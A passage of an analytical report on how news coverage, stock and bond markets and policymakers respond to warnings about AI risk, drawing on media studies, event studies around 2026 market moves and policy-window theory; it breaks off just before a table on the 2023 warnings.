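Editors look for *news value*, the qualities that make readers likely to care, such as conflict, novelty, large consequences or a famous name. A claim that AI could kill everyone concerns large consequences, but it becomes less novel each time someone repeats it. Coxon's fears were already familiar, but his resignation added novelty and put him in conflict with a company he had joined for its caution.

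News outlets also favour AI academics with ties to industry. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched 114 outlets from 1980 to 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions and more than half received none. Within this group, how often other researchers cited someone made no detectable difference to their press mentions. But the 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of all mentions, more than nine times as many per person as the rest.

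Company press offices probably explain some of this gap. Companies also hire academics who are already famous, so in some cases the fame came first. The researchers counted all mentions, not only warnings. But if journalists choose warnings in the same way, newspapers will over-represent warnings from people with a financial stake, and the money hypothesis will look stronger than it should.

A story also needs a *peg*, a current event that gives editors a reason to publish it today. Hawking and Russell used a Hollywood film as theirs in 2014, but companies supply the peg more often. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and a colleague, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence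 dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. With so much coverage tied to company news, researchers' worries are likely to appear in print when companies have something to announce.

Other outlets then repeat the story. One reporter at a British tabloid told Brennen and colleagues that rewriting quotes from other publications was "basically bridging the line with stealing". Because outlets reuse each other's quotes, a researcher who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more.

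The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose researchers give 20 warnings a month in both a quiet year and a boom. In the quiet year, journalists report one warning a month and two other outlets copy the story, which makes three articles. In the boom, journalists report five and 20 other outlets copy each story, which makes 105. Coverage is 35 times as great, although the number of warnings is the same.

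### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls, using the environment as his main example. His *issue-attention cycle* has five stages:

1. The problem exists and may already alarm specialists, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and many people expect a quick solution.
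3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest declines as they become discouraged or bored.
5. Another problem replaces it, and the old one receives only occasional attention.

For AI, Downs's cycle predicts that researchers will worry long before the public does, that attention will jump after a striking event, and that it will fall again even if the danger remains. The years from 2023 to 2025 roughly fit. Alarm rose after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and politicians then began to talk more about how caution might slow growth and weaken their position in competition with China. The cycle also explains 2025 better than the attention hypothesis does, since many politicians lost interest in the risks that year despite the investment boom.

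The renewed alarm of 2026 is harder to interpret. Downs allowed for old problems to regain attention occasionally and gave no fixed length for any stage, so his model fits almost any sequence of rises and falls. He also thought the cycle applied best to problems that were not exciting in themselves, but new AI models keep giving journalists something to write about, which could delay the decline in attention. *Risk Communication in Asian Countries* (2020) notes that some issues do not follow the five stages, and that organisations founded during a period of high attention often outlast it.

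Bursts of attention are usually short. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) identified 88 peaks in news coverage and Google searches on nine subjects. They lasted 1.7 months on average, and 65 lasted one month. Amodei's September essay followed Coxon's resignation well within a burst of that length. A researcher who needed three months to write a careful response would probably have missed the burst.

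### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) has the longest data series on news coverage of AI. It covers more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had set up the AAAI panel of 2008–09, so he helped create some of the news the study counted. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and judged whether it was really about AI, how optimistic it was, and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears.

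The share of articles that discussed AI fell after the collapse of 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

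If the newspaper had just written more about AI of every kind, that share would have stayed level. Either more people were expressing the fear of runaway machines or journalists had become more interested in it, and a count of published articles can't show which. The share was low in the 1980s, even though money was plentiful for part of that decade, so a boom alone was not enough to raise it. The rise in AI coverage from late 2009 began during a weak economy, several years before the large investments in deep learning.

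The figures for loss of control are rough. The workers found only 231 mentions in 30 years, an average of fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if one of the three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, it missed no correct labels, but about a fifth of the labels it accepted were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but also lost 41% of the correct labels. A classifier trained on the same data found a similar rise in loss-of-control comments on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the trend is probably real even if the yearly values are unreliable.

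The method hardly works for earlier decades. Only 40 of the newspaper's article summaries from 1956 to 1986 mention AI, and the earliest of these is from 1977. A search for the term would therefore miss the coverage of both Wiener's lecture and Weizenbaum's book.

### Who warned in Swedish newspapers

Opinion articles record researchers' own decisions more closely than news reports do, because writers choose to submit them, although editors still decide whether to print them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the debate and opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. They classified each article's main argument as concerning a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk (concrete and present), or no risk.

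| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Campaign groups and charities | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Academics wrote most of the 11 articles about long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of them. Only one had authors solely from industry, which counts against the idea that companies were the source of the fear of extinction in Sweden. Computer scientists wrote 15 articles, 13 of them about short-term risks and none about long-term risk. A count limited to people who do technical AI work would therefore find almost no warnings of extinction among these articles.

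The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and most of the increase was in articles about short-term risks. The line between the two kinds of risk depends heavily on judgement, but each article was read by only one of the three coders, so their agreement can't be calculated. One coder had co-written two of the articles, so the other coders read those.

### Peaks, releases and open letters

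The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025. It found the most notable peak in January 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and further surges in May 2023 and early 2024, which it attributed partly to advances in the technology. That explanation is weakest for May 2023. Google launched PaLM 2 that month, but Hinton's resignation also became public and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. A monthly count can't separate the effects of these events. March 2023 is not among the main peaks, although the pause letter, the most famous warning of that spring, was published that month.

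*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examined 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage of AI rose tenfold and focused more on experts and political leaders. This suggests that a new product can increase the number of published warnings by prompting journalists to seek out experts, including some who had been worried for years.

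Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, analysed 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same group of Dutch adults several times. The amount of coverage rose and then fell, but its overall tone stayed stable despite the two famous statements of that spring. People who saw more of the coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed, but they did not become more negative about its effect on society or expect a larger effect.

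*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a University of Vienna master's thesis (Paluch, 2026), compared the language of American news articles in the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The tone became significantly more negative only after GPT-3. That release came in mid-2020, when the pandemic was making all kinds of news gloomier, so the change may have little to do with AI. Paluch's search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which would miss articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

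Coverage of risk does not always rise with investment either. Bruinsma and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nguyen, in which 47% of articles about AI between 2010 and 2021 explicitly mentioned data risks such as surveillance and cybercrime. Those mentions declined in 2020 and 2021, while corporate investment in AI more than tripled from its 2019 level. The pandemic may again be responsible, since it left less room for other worries.

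Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a more cautious tone in three leading American newspapers, but their articles were more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own products. These results don't support the common complaint that journalists write about little except killer robots. A company can therefore get favourable publicity by announcing a product, without frightening anyone. This makes the advertising hypothesis less plausible as a general account of why companies warn, though a frightening claim might still attract more attention than an ordinary launch.

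### Do stories about extinction distract people?

When company chiefs signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said such talk distracted people from present harms. That June, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already dangerous. *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial.

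*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

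Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much the ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
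| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six differences was in the direction the critics predicted. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared when they repeated the experiment. In every group of the June experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

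This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individual readers forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered after seeing five headlines once, whereas the public in 2023 and 2026 saw such stories for weeks. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, since a high score for one didn't limit the scores they could give the others, while editors have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

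Among the Swedish articles, those about present harms increased more after ChatGPT's release than those about long-term risk, which is a little evidence about what editors select. Swoboda and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Grunewald that found policymakers and the public were still discussing present harms as talk of extinction grew. Neither finding shows how much more attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

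### Are warnings steady while attention changes?

The news data support the attention hypothesis well in one respect, that coverage can change much faster than researchers' opinions, but attention has not followed the regular cycle the hypothesis also predicts. Coverage rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction in the AI Impacts surveys did not change between 2022 and 2023. The *New York Times* series has one long decline, from 1987 to 1995, and then a strong rise from 2009. The bursts of 2023 and 2026 came on top of a long upward trend. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks, broadly defined, rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026).

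The claim that researchers warn at a steady rate remains largely untested, because these studies counted what newspapers printed, not the warnings journalists ignored. The size of the employees' July 2026 petition suggests that the rate can change. Coverage may prompt warnings by showing worried researchers that others agree with them and by leading journalists to contact them, so the number of warnings would rise with attention even if researchers' private opinions stayed the same.

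Comparing similar warnings from different years suggests roughly how much timing matters. The AAAI panel of 2009 and the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 are fairly similar. Both came out of meetings of AI experts and asked for research on keeping AI safe, without proposing a pause or any new law. Horvitz, who organised the panel, also signed the letter. The panel met during the financial crisis, and the letter came out during a boom.

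Although the year was quiet, the panel made the front page of the *New York Times*, as Fast and Horvitz note. The article appeared in July, five months after the meeting and before the panel had published its report, so no obvious event prompted it. The reporter was John Markoff, who later wrote about Wiener's lost essay. His long interest in the subject probably explains much of the panel's publicity.

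In 2015 the story no longer depended on one reporter. The letter had famous supporters, and Musk's donation a few days later gave journalists a new reason to write about it. Fast and Horvitz quote a *New York Times* article from that year that presents AI as a worry of people like Musk and Hawking. The extra attention may therefore have come from famous names rather than the boom. The two are hard to separate because the boom had helped bring Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, into the debate.

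## How financial markets respond to warnings

News coverage shows that a warning reached people. Share prices are better evidence of whether people believed it enough to act on it, because investors who misjudge a warning lose money. Share prices also help test the advertising hypothesis, which holds that warnings draw investment.

### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall after a warning proves little by itself. An *event study* compares a share's return (its percentage gain or loss) around a dated event with the return expected without the event. It has five steps:

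1. Find the first moment when investors could trade on the news. Amodei published his first pacing essay on a Saturday, so investors in New York could first respond on Monday 14 September 2026.
2. Choose how many days to measure. A short period lets in less unrelated news, but a longer one catches slow reactions.
3. Take an earlier period, often about a year, and fit a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's. The slope of the line, beta, shows how strongly the share moves with the market. Alpha is the share's average return on days when the market does not move.
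4. Calculate the *abnormal return*, the part of the share's return that general market movement does not explain.
5. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily variation around the line.

The formula for the fourth step is

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

On 14 September the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip makers, fell 5.86%. If we assume that the chip index has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.8, values not estimated from past prices, the market's fall explains a drop of 1.8 × 0.48% = 0.86% in the chip index. That leaves an abnormal return of −5.0%. If we also assume that the index's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.8% on ordinary days, this one was about 2.8 standard deviations below average. With normally distributed returns, a move at least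 that large in either direction would happen about once every nine months.

The choice of beta hardly matters because the market moved little that day. A beta of 1.2 gives an abnormal return of −5.3%, and a beta of 2.4 gives −4.7%. The standard deviation matters much more. If it were 2.5%, the fall would be only two standard deviations, and a move of that size happens about once a month. Chip shares were volatile in 2026, and the index had fallen at least as far on one day in July, so the fall of 14 September was large but not extraordinary.

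### Monday 14 September 2026

| Share or index | Change at the close | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Large companies of all kinds |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −5.9% | Chip makers |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Sells the leading AI chips |
| Intel | −5.6% | Sells chips |
| Corning, Teradyne, Coherent | −12% or worse | Supply other hardware |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | −10.7% | Large investor in OpenAI |
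| Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | +2% or more | Build data centres |
| CrowdStrike | +14% | Sells cybersecurity |

These closing figures come from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* and, for Intel, 정's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026).

Other reports give different numbers, mostly because journalists wrote them before trading ended. The Tribune's *Global AI stocks decline as top industry leaders urge for deceleration* reports that SoftBank fell 13.2%, which matches its lowest price of the day. Going by the prices in its own article, Mint's headline figure of 14% is too high even for that low. The Tribune also reports that Meta fell more than 1.4%, but Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that it was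 up by roughly the same amount by late morning in New York. Meta ended the day higher still.

Besides the warnings, investors had news about oil and interest rates that day. Brent crude oil settled 1% higher at $105.68 a barrel after new attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at about 90%. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits in the distant future. But expensive oil and high rates hurt most companies, so they can't easily explain why chip makers' shares fell on a day when their biggest customers' shares rose.

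Profit-taking is a better rival explanation. Even after the fall, the chip index was 84% higher than a year before, so many investors had large gains to protect. Art Hogan, a strategist at the investment bank B. Riley Wealth, told the *Wall Street Journal* (republished by Hindustan Times) that anyone looking for a reason to sell "got a good one over the weekend". If he was right, the warnings prompted the fall in chip shares that Monday, and the earlier gains contributed to its size. President Trump dismissed the warnings during trading hours, so closing prices also reflect his reply.

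SoftBank's fall is even harder to attribute. Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would not list in 2026, which delayed when SoftBank could sell its stake on a public market. In June, SoftBank's shares had fallen about 13% during trading on reports of such a delay alone, according to National Herald's *SoftBank shares tumble on reports of possible delay to OpenAI IPO*. An event study of SoftBank would also have to use a Japanese index as its market benchmark, because trading in Tokyo ended before New York opened.

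### What investors seemed to expect

The split between chip makers and their customers looks more like a bet on lower spending than a sudden fear of catastrophe, which would have given investors little reason to buy Microsoft. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and rely on those they already had. Amazon had done something similar when it cut back warehouse construction after the pandemic. The cloud companies' revenue could keep growing while their costs fell, but Nvidia would lose orders.

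The other gains fit this interpretation. CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of attack that had prompted the warnings. ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose between 4% and 7.4%, after falling in previous days because investors feared competition from AI companies. Slower progress at those companies would give older software firms time to catch up, as the technology analyst Dan Ives argued that day.

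Yet few analysts expected a real slowdown. Luria noted that no company had announced a halt to training. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*) that a slowdown would not be "material". Prices can move a lot even if most investors agree with him. If a real slowdown would cut the value of chip makers by 40%, a 5% fall would mean that investors had raised their estimate of its probability by only 12.5 percentage points.

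The shares that depend most on AI investment fell after the year's most prominent warning, which is evidence against the simplest form of the advertising hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about the companies that gave the warning, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had public shares. Prospective buyers still valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, so the essay does not seem to have deterred them.

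### The following weeks

The wider market recovered within a week. On 21 September the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record, 3.6% above its level on the 14th. The chip index rose 4.3% that day, and AMD reached a market value of $1 trillion for the first time. Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reported that investors saw signs of continued growth in AI spending despite the warnings. Oil prices and bond yields also fell, so much of the gain probably came from a general improvement in the market. With the same assumed beta of 1.8, the chip index's abnormal return was only +1.6%.

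The chip index fell much further in October, losing 15.7% over eight consecutive trading days of decline, its longest losing streak since 2008. The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* attributed the fall to higher interest rates and unease about how companies would pay for AI. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell more than 25% in a week over its $50 billion of debt.

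The event-study formula also works for periods of several days. Between 6 and 19 October the chip index fell 14.4% and the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The abnormal return is −14.4% + 1.8 × 1.6%, or about −11.5%. If daily abnormal returns are independent, their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over nine trading days it is 1.8% × 3 = 5.4%. The October fall was therefore about 2.1 standard deviations. That is less unusual for its length than the fall of 14 September, but the worries about debt in October cost investors in chip shares more than twice as much as the call to slow down had in September.

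### Anthropic's listing and the second essay

Anthropic's shares began trading after a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia had unsettled investors. The company still set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared the same day.

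| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Offer price set; *The MisAnthropic Statement* | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Lowest price of the first two weeks | $73.85 |
| 27 November | Close | $91.88 |
| 30 November | Close; second pacing essay | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Close; Nasdaq-100 announcement | $121.04 |

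The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. They probably placed most of those orders before the statement came out, so the offer price is weak evidence of the statement's effect. But they had already had more than three weeks to read the 93 pages on risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Those pages warned that the company's technology might cause a catastrophe, and investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares.

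Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, which explains investors' interest in the shares more simply than the warnings do. Newly listed shares often rise because the banks that sell them set the offer price cautiously, so the 17% rise on the first day doesn't show that investors rejected the statement's criticism. The shares fell below $83 on 24 November, six days after the statement, which is too late to attribute the fall to it with any confidence.

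On 30 November Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to its value. Some reports put the rise at about 7%, but finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) shows that this was the gain at around 11 a.m. in New York.

The timing matters because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to own the shares in it, whatever their managers think of the company, and they tend to buy close to the change. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists two other possible causes: speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also gained 8.3% and 10.1%,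 according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), so some of the day's news was affecting more than one company.

An event study can't separate these causes. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the essay, far too few to estimate a beta or normal daily variation. In those six days they ranged from under $74 to over $111. They rose another 8.3% on 3 December, when there was no new essay but Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its index of 100 large companies. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) cites JPMorgan's estimate that index funds would have to buy about $12.7 billion of the shares as a result.

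The critic at Tech Trenches admits that nobody can tell how much of the rise on 30 November came from the essay, but concludes that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion is reasonable, although forced buying could have hidden a small loss. Investors may also have already expected the delay, since the prospectus had mentioned one in October, and an event study measures only the response to new information.

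### Ten years of risk news

A day's prices can reflect too many things, so economists also look for patterns over thousands of days. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, a 2026 paper by Yanhui Shen, examines whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk earn different returns from other shares. Owning shares in many companies protects investors against one company's accidents but not against a risk that affects most companies at once, so they will hold the shares most exposed to that risk only if they expect a higher return. Economists call such a risk *priced*.

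Shen began with 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term for AI and one word for risk or uncertainty. A statistical model sorted these articles into 18 topics by which words occurred together. Shen then read the 20 most typical articles in each topic, with an AI model as a second reader, and dropped four topics in which fewer than five articles were about harm from AI.

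Next, Shen compared the vocabulary of the other 14 topics with descriptions of seven kinds of risk in an MIT catalogue. Only four kinds matched any topic closely enough to count: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen calculated a daily score for each of these, which rises when the newspaper prints more articles on the subject or when its articles focus on it more. Investors already expect some news, so Shen used only the part of each score that the previous day's score did not predict.

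Shen then estimated how strongly each share responded to the surprises and sorted the shares into five groups by sensitivity. Returns differed reliably between the groups only for misinformation news. The most sensitive group earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive (about 6% to 7% a year), after adjustment for other influences on returns. The effect was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions of a second test, which followed about 3,700 companies, and it was present before ChatGPT's release.

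Shen interprets a high misinformation score as a sign that AI rules are becoming clearer, and doubts that fake news is the only AI risk that matters to investors. The score comes from a single topic, which is mostly about elections, politics and AI regulation. Its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety promises. Companies that invest heavily gain most from clear rules and suffer most from uncertainty. In line with this reading, the most sensitive shares belonged to companies whose assets were growing fast.

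This explanation is plausible, but Shen arrived at it after seeing which score worked. The gap in sensitivity between the highest and lowest groups also shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen formed them, which suggests that much of the original difference was due to chance. Without adjustment for other influences, the difference in returns was not statistically significant.

The study also can't show whether investors care about losing control of AI. The catalogue has a category for unsafe and failing AI systems, but Shen never tested it because none of the 14 topics matched it closely enough. The newspaper did print such warnings, including an article about an AI pioneer's continuing fear of human extinction, but they shared too much vocabulary with other AI news to form a topic that the method could identify as a separate risk.

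### Interest rates and the end of the world

Bonds may be more informative than shares about the largest risks. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to change the world soon would save less, whether they expected a good outcome or a terrible one. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. Borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining savings. A simplified version of the formula is

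r = ρ + m + γg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's ordinary impatience, m is the annual chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The last term, γ, shows how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, m at zero, γ at 2 and growth of 1.5% a year, the real rate is 4%. A 1% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 5%, and so would an extra half a percentage point of growth.

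In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Other economists doubt that rates are so easy to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brings new kinds of goods, for instance, people may still want to save for them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) shows that rates could also rise because people compete for wealth before AI arrives, if the rich will control most of the automated labour. High rates would then reflect this competition as well as expected growth or danger.

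In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested the idea with an event study of bonds. The latest version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Averaging over many dates reduces confounding, because unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down. To check whether the result was due to chance, they compared it with results for other dates in the same years.

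Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines began before the release dates, perhaps because outside experts had seen some of the models early. They were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Expectations of earlier general AI therefore coincided with lower yields, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect.

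In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release lowered the perceived annual chance of either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters by 0.098 percentage points. The fall in yields could instead mean that people expected annual growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, half as much because γ is 2. Taken literally, the result would mean that impressive new AI models made investors less worried about extinction or less hopeful about growth.

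Neither is easy to believe, and there are other explanations. AI's profits may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung and James Paron also question whether falling yields mean pessimism about growth. In other work they suggest that faster AI progress could improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and lower the interest it pays.

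The result also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the releases of the 24 closed models but rose by about as much around those of the 23 open ones, and the effect across all 47 was close to zero. The technology in the two groups is similar, so investors may have been responding to who would profit from it. The open and closed models may also have happened to come out at times when interest rates were moving differently for other reasons.

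The bond studies are therefore good evidence that something changes around model releases, but poor evidence about fear. They also use the dates of releases, not the dates of warnings. Because warnings often follow releases within weeks, a researcher who studied warnings by measuring yields over the same six-week period could easily attribute a model's effect to the warnings about it.

### Why prices may barely register extinction

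Suppose investors come to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, the figure Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026 as his lower limit. At a real interest rate of 4%, a bond that will pay $100 in ten years costs $67.56. In one case out of ten, nobody would be alive to spend the $100, so investors would pay 10% less, or $60.80. The bond's yield would rise to about 5.1%.

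A share whose profits all arrived in ten years would also lose 10% of its value, so its price relative to the bond would not change. Andrews and Farboodi show that the same is true of any two assets that pay out on the same date. The ratio of their prices depends only on possible futures in which money is still worth something.

Event studies of shares can also miss a fear that affects the whole market. If fear of extinction lowered every share price by 2%, the market would fall by 2%, and the formula would subtract that fall as general market movement. A share with a beta of one would then have an abnormal return of zero. Detecting such a fear requires looking at the market's own return, which was −0.48% on 14 September. If that whole fall came from a new fear of extinction, and investors expected most of the profits they were paying for to come after the period of danger, they had raised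 their estimate of the probability of extinction by only about half a percentage point. The increase could have been larger if hopes of higher AI profits offset some of its effect on share prices.

People who are convinced of the danger have little reason to trade on it. An investor can bet against shares by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price, but this makes money only if other investors become frightened while there is still a market. Borrowing money to spend now makes more sense, but the borrower will probably survive and have to repay it, and banks limit how much anyone can borrow. In most markets, a few well-informed traders can correct a wrong price by betting heavily against it, but here they would earn nothing if the catastrophe came first.

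Even a clear rise in interest rates after a warning could have other causes. The ten-year yield passed 5% five days after Hubinger gave his estimate and two days after Amodei's essay. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts such a rise when fear of extinction grows, but yields had already been rising for a month because of inflation and heavy government borrowing. On 21 September the yield fell back below 5% as oil became cheaper, although Hubinger and Amodei had not withdrawn their warnings.

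## How policymakers respond to warnings

Investors sold chip makers' shares on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, while governments take months or years to respond to a warning, and by then many other events could explain what they do. But politicians usually give reasons for their decisions, and bills and orders are dated, so we can often check whether work on a rule began before the warning that supposedly caused it.

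### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why only some well-known problems lead to laws. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the 1970s. In his account, officials come to regard something as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists write proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. Elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a proposal and political will coincide and a law becomes possible. It closes when the event that opened it fades from memory, when new people take office, or when officials think they have dealt with the problem.

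A warning can persuade officials that a problem exists, but it doesn't give them a draft law or the votes to pass one. If Kingdon was right, warnings should lead to rules fastest where somebody has already drafted them. Like Downs's issue-attention cycle, his account is easy to fit to past events, because once a law has passed, anyone can say that a policy window must have been open. The bills that failed are therefore at least as informative as those that passed.

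### Autonomous weapons

Researchers published their open letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015, when debate about the weapons was already under way. Human rights groups had been campaigning for a ban since 2013, and governments had been discussing the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since May 2014. In December 2016, 17 months after the letter, the countries in the talks agreed to set up a formal group of experts. The group adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

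The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty, and several military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed a binding ban. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern, but such resolutions are not binding. Ten years after the letter there was still no treaty. Diplomats recognised the problem and had several proposals throughout, but never enough political agreement.

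### From the 2023 warnings to the first rules

The table shows the number of days from the pause letter of 22 March 2023 and the extinction statement of 30 May to the main official responses.

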